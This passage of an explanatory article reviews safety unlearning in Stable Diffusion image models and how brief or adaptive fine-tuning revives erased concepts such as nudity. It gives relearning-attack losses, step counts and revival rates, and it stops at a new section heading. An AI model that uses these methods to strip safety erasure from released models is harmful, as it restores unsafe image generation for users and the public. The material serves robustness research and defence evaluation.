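# Adaptive fine-tuning attacks on safety-unlearned diffusion models

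## What is a safety-unlearned diffusion model, and what can someone with its weights do?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. Such models learn from very large collections of captioned images from the web, so they also learn to produce images their developers don't want, such as nudity, violence, and imitations of living painters. Safety unlearning, or concept erasure, means changing a trained model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does) so that it stops generating a chosen unsafe concept. Anyone who has the weights of the resulting safety-unlearned model can train it further, which may restore the concept.

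Developers turned to erasure because the alternatives had disappointed them. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened with Stable Diffusion, the openly released model family used in most of this research. The first version came with a filter that blocked unsafe images, but users could switch it off because the code was public. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a standard set of risky prompts, a nudity detector still flagged 417 of the new model's images, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Editing the weights takes far less compute than retraining, and Gandikota and colleagues argued that users could not circumvent it even with access to the weights, but later work found that brief fine-tuning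 can bring an erased concept back.

### From noise to picture

Training starts by spoiling pictures. Take a clean image $x_0$ and a sample $\epsilon$ of Gaussian noise, and mix them in proportions that depend on a step number $t$ between 1 and $T$. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, write the mixture as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

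where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that the designer fixes in advance for each step. At small $t$ the picture is nearly intact, and at $t = T$ almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives the spoiled image, the step number and the caption, and has to work out which noise went in. Its score is the denoising loss:

$$L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c)\sim D,\;t,\;\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

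$\theta$ is the network's weights, $D$ is the training set of images $x_0$ with captions $c$, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$ is the noise the network predicts. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random choices of image, step and noise. Some versions weight the steps differently. Nearly every defence and attack in this field lowers, raises or rewrites this quantity on a chosen set of images.

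To generate a picture, the model begins with pure noise, predicts the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. At each step it usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big].$$

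This is classifier-free guidance. The bracketed term is what the prompt contributes to the prediction, and a scale $s$ above 1 pushes the image further in that direction. One of the best-known erasure methods uses the same arithmetic with the sign reversed.

Stable Diffusion has three networks. A text encoder turns each word or piece of a word in the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The U-Net predicts the noise in a compressed version of the image, called the latent, so $x_t$ above is actually a noisy latent. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels.

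Text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes these layers as taking queries from the image and keys and values from the text. Two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, multiply a word's embedding to give its key and its value. The better a query at some spot in the image matches the key, the more of the value that spot receives. The two matrices therefore link the words "golf ball" to an appearance, but they do not hold everything the model has learned about golf balls. In the earlier erasure paper, Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car, with the word "car" in only one of the prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the word was in the prompt, while self-attention, in which parts of the image attend to one another, contributed in both cases.

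### Taking a concept out

Erasure methods differ in detail but mostly fit a common pattern, which Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, state as

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta).$$

Lowering the harm term $L_{\text{harm}}$ makes the model worse at generating the unwanted concept. The utility term $R$ preserves its behaviour on everything else, and $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between the two.

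The simplest harm term is the negative of the denoising loss on images of the concept. Training then raises the error on pictures of golf balls, for example, until the model can no longer denoise them. The error can grow without limit, so the harm term has no minimum. Yuan and colleagues note that researchers tend to avoid this approach for diffusion models because it damages image quality in general. Li and colleagues still use it in ResAlign, their own defence, alongside a utility term that keeps the noise predictions for harmless prompts close to the original model's.

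More often the method redirects the concept. Instead of making the prediction for "golf ball" bad, it makes that prediction equal to the one the model would give for something harmless:

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c', t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_u, t)\rVert^2\,\right],$$

with $c_u$ the concept to erase and $c'$ its replacement, "parachute" for instance. Four methods that serve again and again as targets or points of comparison, ESD, UCE, SalUn and AdvUnlearn, all redirect in one way or another.

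ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, needs no images at all. It starts from a wish about probabilities: a picture should become less likely the more confidently the original model would label it as the concept $c$. Bayes' rule and some algebra turn this into a target for the noise prediction,

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big],$$

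where $\theta^*$ is a frozen copy of the original model and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is guidance run backwards. The model under training learns to answer the prompt $c$ by steering away from $c$. In the ESD-x variant only the cross-attention layers change, which suits a painter's style that users summon by name. ESD-u changes the U-Net's other layers instead, for concepts such as nudity that turn up when nobody has mentioned them. The choice has side effects: when Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, aspects of his style also disappeared from pictures in the manner of other artists.

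UCE (Unified Concept Editing) dispenses with training. It looks for a new matrix $W$, to replace $W_k$ or $W_v$, that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2.$$

After the edit, concepts in the erase list $E$ produce the key or value of a substitute $c_*$ (an artist's name maps to "art", say), and concepts in the preserve list $P$ keep theirs. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the edit takes under a minute. Image quality suffers when too many concepts are erased. Gandikota and colleagues measured FID, the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), at 14.49 for the unedited model, 15.09 after erasing 100 artists and 72.40 after erasing 500. Yuan and colleagues classify this kind of edit as a "filter" and do not target it with their attack, but it belongs with the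 other erasure methods here because it changes the weights themselves.

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) redirects the concept to a different one and adds the ordinary denoising loss on the remaining data as its utility term. Unlike other methods, it updates only the weights that most strongly affect the denoising loss on the concept's images, by default the top half.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024). It keeps the ESD loss but applies it to adversarial prompts. An inner loop searches for a small change to the prompt that makes the erased model behave like the original, and an outer loop then erases the concept under the changed prompt too. The researchers first applied this training to the U-Net, with modest results, and then switched to the text encoder.

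| Method | Where the concept's prediction goes | What protects everything else | Part that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | away from the concept, by reversed guidance | no separate term | cross-attention (ESD-x) or the rest of the U-Net (ESD-u) |
| UCE | to a substitute's keys and values | a list of preserved concepts | $W_k$ and $W_v$ in cross-attention |
| SalUn | to another concept's prediction | denoising loss on remaining data | the most sensitive weights, half by default |
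| AdvUnlearn | as in ESD, under hostile prompts | match to the original on retained prompts | text encoder |

These methods are not new, but they still serve as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares its method with ESD-x and UCE. They also work as long as nobody interferes with the released model. Fan and colleagues erased ten everyday object classes one at a time, prompted each edited model for its erased class without changing it further, and ran an image classifier on the results. For golf balls, the classifier found no golf ball in 98.8% of SalUn's images and 99.6% of ESD's, compared with 15.4% of Forget-Me-Not's.

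### Three ways of training it further

In full fine-tuning, a user continues the original training on new images, using the denoising loss and updating all the weights, at least those in the U-Net. This option is the most flexible and uses the most memory.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) cuts the cost by restricting how the weights may move. As *LoRA* (2021) sets it out, the original matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, stays frozen, and the user trains an addition to it:

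$$W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

The rank $r$ is small. Suppose $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million entries. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ hold 4,000 entries each, so the user trains 8,000 numbers, 0.8% of the full count. Doubling the rank doubles that figure. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that after training, the user can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, so generating requires no extra computation. The merged model has the same shape and size as the one the developer released.

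DreamBooth answers a different question, namely how to teach a model one particular subject from a handful of pictures. *DreamBooth* (2022) uses about three to five images of, for example, somebody's dog. The user captions them "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare token, a piece of text that carries almost no meaning for the model beforehand. Training on so few pictures could easily turn every dog into this dog, so DreamBooth adds a prior-preservation loss. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the total in latent notation, with $z$ for latents:

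$$L_{\text{DB}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{subj}})\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t,t,c_{\text{prior}})\rVert^2\right].$$

The term with $c_{\text{subj}}$ ("a [V] dog") is the denoising loss on the user's photographs. The term with $c_{\text{prior}}$ ("a dog"), weighted by $\lambda$, is the same loss on images of ordinary dogs that the model generated before fine-tuning. DreamBooth usually updates the whole U-Net and the text encoder.

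LoRA and DreamBooth can be used together, though people often mention them as if they were alternatives. LoRA determines which parameters can change during fine-tuning, while DreamBooth specifies the training data and the loss. An evaluator who reports only "we tested against LoRA" has therefore not stated the loss, the images or the number of training steps.

### Who is training, and what they know

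Anyone who downloads open weights controls all further training, including the images, captions, loss, layers updated, length of the run, and number of attempts. The developer cannot monitor this training or recall the weights. On a hosted fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the weights and runs the training. The customer supplies images and captions and chooses from the settings offered, while the provider can inspect the data beforehand and test the model afterwards. An attack that needs an unusual loss is therefore possible for someone who has the weights but normally not for a customer. Li and colleagues mention hosted services as one reason personalised models have spread. However, they ran their experiments on weights they held themselves, as did Yuan and colleagues, so we can only infer how well the results carry over to a service with its own checks.

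People also fine-tune these models with different aims. A benign user wants to add something else, such as a dog or a watercolour style, and trains on data without the erased concept, with no aim of restoring it. A relearning attack is training meant to restore the concept. The most obvious kind of attacker has images of the concept, but Yuan and colleagues assume one who does not. Their attacker has the model's weights and knows its prompt format, which developers usually publish. He also has either the retain set (the harmless images the defender used to protect the model's general ability) or similar images, which he could generate. He does not need to know what the developer erased. At the other extreme, an adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the training around it.

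Everything above concerns changes to the weights. A larger and older body of work attacks unlearned models through their prompts. For example, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, add a few optimised tokens in front of a prompt and leave the weights unchanged. The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse because both may require access to the weights. A prompt attacker can use the weights to calculate which tokens will work but doesn't change them, so the erasure remains intact for the next user. In a borderline case, the attacker learns a new word embedding from images of the concept. This involves training, but it produces an input, so it counts as a prompt attack here.

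A low success rate for prompt attacks is poor evidence that a model will withstand fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues report that optimised prompts recovered nudity from ESD in 73% of attempts, compared with 21% for AdvUnlearn applied to the text encoder and 65% for AdvUnlearn applied to the U-Net. But Li and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn also fails under fine-tuning, even on harmless images.

### The original is a download away

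Most of these experiments start from a model whose unedited weights are public. ESD, SalUn and AdvUnlearn all used Stable Diffusion v1.4 as their main base model for erasure, and Li and colleagues ran their main tests on it because most of the methods they wanted to compare were available only for that model. Someone who wants what a defender has erased from v1.4 doesn't need a relearning attack, because the unedited model is free to download and works better than any repaired one.

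So the experiments test whether erasure in the weights survives further training, and having the original model lets researchers measure exactly how much of the lost ability returns. A relearning attack matters as a threat only where the attacker cannot get the weights from before the erasure. That would be the case if a developer trained a model privately, erased the dangerous parts, and then released only the erased version or offered only that version for fine-tuning. Benign users can be affected even when the original is available. Someone who picks an unlearned v1.4 because it is the safer base, and then trains it on holiday photographs, can end up with an unsafe model without wanting one.

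Stable Diffusion v1.4 is also an old design. Many newer image models use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with one of them, Stable Diffusion 3. UCE should transfer better, because according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) it works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) presents an erasure method designed for flow-matching models. Researchers have to test separately whether an erasure that holds or fails under fine-tuning on v1.4 would do the same on these models.

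## How does ordinary fine-tuning bring erased concepts back?

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, brief ordinary fine-tuning on harmless images usually restores part of what an erasure method removed. Revival means the return of an erased concept in a model's outputs, as measured by a stated detector and threshold. An attack designed around a particular defence achieves something only if it causes more revival than ordinary fine-tuning with the same images and number of steps.

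### Nudity after two hundred steps

Li and colleagues report the broadest set of figures for nudity. They used the erased models released by the developers of ESD, AdvUnlearn and SafeGen, the last of which retrains the self-attention layers so that explicit pictures come out as a mosaic. They trained each model for 200 steps on the ordinary denoising loss and averaged the results over three random seeds. Before and after training, they generated images from the 931 prompts in I2P's sexual category and measured the share that a nudity detector flagged, called the inappropriate rate (IP). The unedited v1.4 has an IP of 0.360. In a further comparison, they added three more erasure methods, RACE, RECE and Receler.

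| Method | IP after erasure | After training on DreamBench++ | After training on DiffusionDB | Lost ground regained on DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 0.120 | 0.315 | 0.334 | 89% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.298 | 82% |
| RACE | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.217 | 57% |
| ESD | 0.068 | 0.166 | 0.221 | 52% |
| Receler | 0.063 | 0.142 | 0.183 | 40% |
| RECE | 0.043 | 0.074 | 0.116 | 23% |

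The last column divides the rise in IP by the IP gap between the erased model and the original. AdvUnlearn had the lowest IP of the six before training, yet training closed 82% of its gap, so a low IP right after erasure is a poor predictor of how much of the erasure will survive. An adaptive attacker could raise IP only a little further for SafeGen and AdvUnlearn, because ordinary training on DiffusionDB already brings them within about 0.03 and 0.06 of the original.

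The rise in IP after fine-tuning seems specific to erased models. As a partial control, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the unedited v1.4 with DreamBooth, LoRA and two other personalisation methods, on subjects such as dogs and Pokémon, and its IP stayed between 0.32 and 0.37. A second classifier, run on a different set of prompts, also ranked SafeGen, AdvUnlearn and ESD in the same order after fine-tuning on each dataset, so the pattern does not depend on one detector.

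AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, but the usual fine-tuning script trains only the U-Net and would leave that edit intact. Li and colleagues wanted the worst case for each method, so they also trained AdvUnlearn's text encoder and the small adapters that Receler inserts. Someone who trains only the U-Net might see less revival than the 0.298 reported for AdvUnlearn.

LCFDSD, an earlier method designed to withstand fine-tuning on harmful images, further trains the ESD model from the table. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, its two versions had an IP of 0.224 and 0.247, compared with 0.166 for plain ESD. Both were also worse than plain ESD after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

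### How harmless were the pictures?

The two datasets come with different levels of assurance that their images are harmless. DreamBench++ is a small collection for testing personalised generation, and according to Li and colleagues, its publisher certifies that it contains no harmful images. They sampled from its "human" and "style" categories. DiffusionDB holds 14 million pairs of prompts and images from users of public Stable Diffusion channels on Discord. Li and colleagues chose 100 of these pairs and treat them as benign, but give no comparable assurance that they are.

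This matters because a small share of unsafe images can have a large effect. When Li and colleagues swapped sexually explicit images into the training data, the IP of most earlier methods approached the original model's once a fifth or more of the data was unsafe. A few unsuitable pictures among the 100 could therefore account for some of the gap between AdvUnlearn's scores of 0.104 and 0.298. Another possible cause is that the DiffusionDB images were generated by Stable Diffusion, so training on them pulls a model towards the behaviour of unedited Stable Diffusion models, whatever the pictures show. Li and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, so the DreamBench++ column is safer evidence that clean data can revive erased concepts. IP still rose there for all six methods, by factors ranging from 1.7 for RECE to 5.7 for AdvUnlearn.

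### Celebrities, cars and Iron Man

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on four tasks and found that named people and objects mostly don't stay erased more reliably than nudity, even though nudity is a more diffuse concept. They call the return of erased concepts "concept resurgence". In one task they erased 100 celebrities from v1.4 and then fine-tuned on 250 generated images of ten others. In another they erased automobiles, ships and birds and then fine-tuned on subjects such as trout, roses and lobsters. Most runs used LoRA for 1,000 steps, while those for UCE used full fine-tuning. A face classifier scored the celebrities, and CLIP, an image-text model, scored the objects. For unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment), the score was the share of images that the Q16 classifier flagged.

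| Method | 100 celebrities, before → after | Three objects, before → after | Unsafe content, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.355 | no usable model |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
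| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

EraseDiff on objects is the clearest case of erased concepts returning. The erased model almost never produced a recognisable automobile, ship or bird, but after fine-tuning on unrelated things it did so nearly every time. MACE, which combines a direct edit like UCE's with LoRA training, had its erasure weaken somewhat for celebrities but not for objects, and UCE's results barely changed.

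Several other entries in the table are weaker evidence than they look because the original erasure had not worked. These include SalUn's 0.831 on objects, which had a spread of 0.531 across runs, and UCE's steady score on unsafe content, which was already 0.649 before fine-tuning. The result for unsafe content is cleaner on Stable Diffusion v2.1, where ESD reduced the flagged share to 0.155 and fine-tuning raised it again to 0.780. Revival was smaller on the remaining task, erasing the character Iron Man. EraseDiff went from 0 to 0.367, ESD went from 0 to 0.100, and UCE stayed at 0.

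The fine-tuning data was also fairly close to the erased concepts, although it was described as "unrelated". Other celebrities are similar to the erased ones, and the training prompts in the unsafe task came from I2P itself, though they were limited to those for which Q16 had flagged none of ten sample images. Users do realistically add new faces to a model, but these results don't show how much fine-tuning on landscapes, for example, would revive the erased concepts.

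Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to bring back some of ten celebrities erased by MACE. Erasing more concepts at once made concepts erased by ESD markedly more likely to return, but had no visible effect on the other six methods. With four of the methods, the fine-tuned model occasionally generated an erased concept when prompted for something else, such as an automobile when prompted for an airplane. This happened on fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts.

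### Training on the erased concept itself

Benign fine-tuning leaves the concept out of the data. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, put it back in. They erased ten everyday objects and five painters' styles from v1.4 with ESD and with UCE, and then ran DreamBooth on pictures of each erased concept. This is a relearning attack, though one with a standard personalisation recipe. An image classifier measured the objects:

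| | Original v1.4 | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After "ESD-attack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, average of ten objects | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE, average of ten objects | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |
| UCE, golf ball only | 93.3% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 90.5% |

The DreamBooth results do not establish Liu and Zhang's conclusion that erased concepts lie dormant in the weights. DreamBooth is designed to teach a model subjects it has never seen, so some success would follow even if the erasure had removed every trace of the concept. The results lack a control, such as running the same fine-tuning on a concept the model never knew and comparing how fast it learns. For chain saws, the UCE model scored 98.5% after DreamBooth, well above the original model's 77.3%, which looks more like fresh learning from the example pictures than like recovery. Training on a concept can also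 disrupt what a model already does. UCE had hardly erased golf balls, and DreamBooth then cut their score from 68.5% to 15.0%.

The ESD-attack turns ESD's own training target around and trains the model towards

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_*,t) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big],$$

with $c$ "a photo of a church", for example, $c_*$ the more general "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ the strength. It matters a great deal which model supplies these predictions. Liu and Zhang write the erased weights as $\theta'$ but the target with $\theta$, and they do not settle the question in words. After ESD, the erased model's bracketed difference points away from churches, so adding more of it should suppress them further. The near-complete recovery to 76.7% makes sense if the original model supplied the target. In that case the attack copies knowledge from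 the original into the erased model, and it reveals little about what the erased weights had kept.

The style scores are harder to use. Liu and Zhang report a similarity of 0.226 between the original model's pictures and a description of Caravaggio's style, and 0.971 after DreamBooth on the ESD model. The original scores between 0.19 and 0.30 on all five painters, so it's doubtful that the higher number measures the same thing. The cost of the attacks is clearer: on one consumer graphics card, restoring the cassette player took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with the ESD-attack. (The original model itself produced a recognisable cassette player only 6.75% of the time.)

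### DiMRA, or a long run on everything else

An attacker who has no pictures of the concept can train on everything else for a long time. Yuan and colleagues call this the Diffusion Model Relearning Attack, or DiMRA. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{DiMRA}}(\theta) = L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta; D_{\text{aux}}),$$

the ordinary denoising loss on an auxiliary dataset $D_{\text{aux}}$ that leaves the erased concept out. Nothing in the formula distinguishes it from benign fine-tuning. The differences are the intent and the attack budget, meaning the steps, images and compute that the attacker can spend.

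Yuan and colleagues trained a small diffusion model for a million steps on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, then erased one class at a time. They attacked the erased models for 60,000 steps, far more than the 200 in Li and colleagues' experiments. Before the attack, all the erased models scored 0 on the erased class. When the attacker had the same images that the defender had used to protect the other classes, automobiles returned in as many as 75% of the pictures from a model erased with SalUn for 10,000 steps. With similar images that the model had not seen, the figure was 45%. Sfront, which raises the denoising loss on the unwanted class, did worse, at 100% and 92%. These figures are the peaks reached during the attack. An attacker who doesn't know what was erased couldn't identify the peak, so a typical result would be somewhat lower.

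The larger test used a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5 adapted to 50 painting styles, with Van Gogh's erased. Here the length of the unlearning made a great difference for some methods:

| Method | Van Gogh after DiMRA, 1,000 unlearning steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ESD | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| EraseDiff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SalUn | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
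| SHS | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The auxiliary pictures in this test came from the original model. A real attacker would have only the erased model, and Yuan and colleagues assume that its pictures of other styles would work as well. This may be true, but as with DiffusionDB, the original model's pictures may reflect some of that model's general tendencies as well as their subjects. An evaluator could check by generating the auxiliary set with the erased model.

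### Do the weights just fall back?

The experiments show that fine-tuning can revive erased concepts, but the reasons are much less settled. Yuan and colleagues offer the simplest account. In their account, the weights start at a local minimum of the denoising loss, a point from which any small change makes the model worse at removing noise. Erasure moves the weights away from this minimum, but the utility term keeps them close to it. If the harm term has no stable minimum of its own, the weights end up on the slope around the old one. Further training on harmless data then moves them back down, and the concept returns along with the model's other original abilities.

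The premise fits a method like Sfront well, since an error that can grow without limit never settles. It is a weaker fit for methods that redirect the concept, because their harm term can't go below zero and reaches zero when the model treats "golf ball" exactly like "parachute". Yuan and colleagues reply that the redirected target makes no sense at small $t$, when the noisy image still plainly shows a golf ball but the model has to predict the noise as though it showed a parachute. This could keep the loss from settling, although a network with enough capacity could learn to make that prediction.

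Their own results only partly support this explanation. Longer unlearning should move the weights further away, and for SalUn and SHS revival does fall steeply with length. But SalUn's loss is the same at 1,000 steps as at 5,000, so a loss that never converges cannot by itself explain why revival drops from 0.78 to 0.09. ESD and CA also redirect the concept, yet their revival stayed above 0.9 at every length. Sfront damaged the CIFAR-10 model so badly that its behaviour was no longer close to the original's, but automobiles still came back in up to 96% of pictures after its longer run. Non-convergence therefore remains a conjecture. There is better support for the claim that erasure often leaves the weights where ordinary training can lead them back.

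### When two gradients point the same way

A more general account asks what a single training step does to the concept. Define two losses. $L_{\text{ft}}(\theta)$ is the denoising loss on the fine-tuning data, and $L_{\text{con}}(\theta)$ is the denoising loss on images of the erased concept with their usual captions. A low $L_{\text{con}}$ means that the model is good at denoising golf balls when the caption mentions them. Their gradients, $g_{\text{ft}}$ and $g_{\text{con}}$, list how fast each loss rises as each weight increases. Fine-tuning with step size $h$ moves the weights against the first of these:

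$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - h\,g_{\text{ft}}.$$

To first order, the concept's loss changes by its gradient times this movement:

$$L_{\text{con}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{con}}(\theta) \approx -h\; g_{\text{ft}}\cdot g_{\text{con}}.$$

If the inner product of $g_{\text{ft}}$ and $g_{\text{con}}$ is positive, a small fine-tuning step lowers the concept's loss, and the model gets better at generating golf balls without training on images of them. Suppose the model has two weights, with $g_{\text{ft}} = (2, 1)$ and $g_{\text{con}} = (1, -0.5)$. The product is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the concept's loss by about 0.015. With $g_{\text{con}} = (-1, 1)$, the product is $-1$, and the same step raises the loss by 0.01.

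In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) state that a fine-tuning step undoes the erasure when the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the "unlearning loss" have a positive product, because the step then increases the unlearning loss. They credit the idea to George and colleagues. The sign is wrong if the unlearning loss is the quantity that erasure lowers, because a positive product then means that the step lowers it too, which would deepen the erasure. With $L_{\text{harm}} = -L_{\text{con}}$, for instance, revival requires a negative product between the gradients of $L_{\text{ft}}$ and $L_{\text{harm}}$. The statement is correct only if its unlearning loss is the concept's denoising loss and "increases" is changed to "decreases".

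The first-order relation follows from calculus and holds for any small enough step. But it may not explain the revival in the tables above, because over many steps the changes add up, both gradients change direction as the weights move, and the neglected terms grow with the step size. One could test the explanation directly by recording the inner product throughout fine-tuning and checking whether its running total predicts the fall in $L_{\text{con}}$. Aladawi and colleagues argue for it less directly, from the success of their defence, which is based on the same geometry.

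Why should the two gradients agree at all, when the fine-tuning pictures contain no golf balls? The idea of weights displaced from an old minimum supplies a possible answer. Suppose the original weights were near a minimum of both losses, and erasure moved them by a small amount $\delta$. Near a minimum, the gradient is roughly the loss's curvature times the displacement, so

$$g_{\text{ft}}\cdot g_{\text{con}} \approx \delta^{\top} H_{\text{ft}} H_{\text{con}}\,\delta,$$

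where each $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in question. If golf balls and other pictures rely on the same weights in similar ways, the two matrices resemble each other and the product is positive. Both losses then pull the weights back in the same direction. If instead erasure moved the weights only in directions to which the fine-tuning data is indifferent, $H_{\text{ft}}\delta$ is close to zero and there is little revival. On this reasoning, displacement from a shared minimum produces gradient alignment whether or not the unlearning loss would ever have converged. It remains an inference from a local approximation.

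Suriyakumar and colleagues analyze a linear model in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise as $Wx_t$, and erasure sets its output to zero in the concept's directions. They derive lower bounds on how strongly fine-tuning acts in those directions, and conclude that any overlap with the fine-tuning gradients brings some resurgence. But the gradient's part in the erased directions is $-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P$, where $P$ is the projection onto them, and this does not depend on the fine-tuning images. It comes from the noise, which has a component in every direction and which the erased matrix no longer predicts in these. The weights therefore return whatever the images show. If the images have no variation in those directions, the retrained matrix removes everything there as noise, and the concept stays away. The model thus shows that weights can return after erasure, but not that a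 concept such as golf balls returns with them. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their analysis extends to nonlinear networks.

### Does it matter where the edit was made?

Some evidence suggests that the location of the erasure edit within the model affects how easily a concept returns. Aladawi and colleagues used four methods to erase golf balls and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then trained each model in ten stages on images from Stable Diffusion 3, in an order taken from George and colleagues. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and its image-text similarity nearly matched the original model's. With ESD-u, which changes the U-Net outside cross-attention, golf balls returned at checkpoint 1 and Van Gogh's style at checkpoint 6. With ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, golf balls returned at checkpoint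 4 and Van Gogh's style did not return. Because the two variants use the same loss, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of location, though for only two concepts.

Aladawi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that ordinary fine-tuning updates the weights ESD-u changed, whereas restoring the link between words and appearance after ESD-x takes a more concentrated signal. But full fine-tuning also updates the cross-attention weights that ESD-x changed, so updating the edited weights can't be the whole reason. Later, to explain why their own defence failed to help ESD-x with golf balls, they say that fine-tuning after ESD-x needs "less gradient accumulation" because it only has to restore that link. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, and they tested neither separately.

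Their threshold also misses partial revival. It counts Receler as robust on golf balls, though recognition rose from about 5% to 20%, and UCE as robust on Van Gogh, though recognition rose from 11% to 24%. UCE could not be tested for revival on golf balls because the classifier still recognised 80% of them before fine-tuning. Liu and Zhang reported 68.5% for the same method and object, which suggests that this failure to erase was not due to chance.

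The location of the edit cannot be the only factor. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that their main experiments mostly edited the cross-attention layers, yet celebrities returned after ESD but not after UCE. They also fine-tuned only the cross-attention layers of a model from which UCE had erased 100 celebrities, so that training acted directly on the edited weights, and recognition stayed at 0.001. They conjecture that UCE is robust because it maps each name straight to a more general concept such as "a celebrity", whereas MACE works on the surrounding words.

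UCE's preserve list may be another reason. The edit causes almost no error on captions similar to those on the list, so fine-tuning on such captions has almost nothing to correct. This is the case above where $H_{\text{ft}}\delta$ is close to zero. ESD has no such list, and its side effects on other concepts give later training something to repair. RECE, which also edits cross-attention by projection, had the smallest rise in IP of the six methods in Li and colleagues' comparison. This explanation is also conjecture. One could test it by fine-tuning a UCE model on captions far from its preserve list and checking whether the erased names work again.

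## What makes a fine-tuning attack adaptive?

A fine-tuning attack is adaptive when the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design it. Most of the runs described so far aren't adaptive. Two hundred steps of ordinary training, LoRA on ten new celebrities and DiMRA's 60,000 steps would all have been much the same whichever erasure method the developer had used. The ESD-attack comes closer, because its loss was based on ESD's. It restored more objects than DreamBooth did on ESD models, but fewer on UCE models, where its loss wasn't based on the defence. Some of its success on ESD may have come from the original model's predictions, but which attack worked better still depended on the defence.

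### The defender commits first

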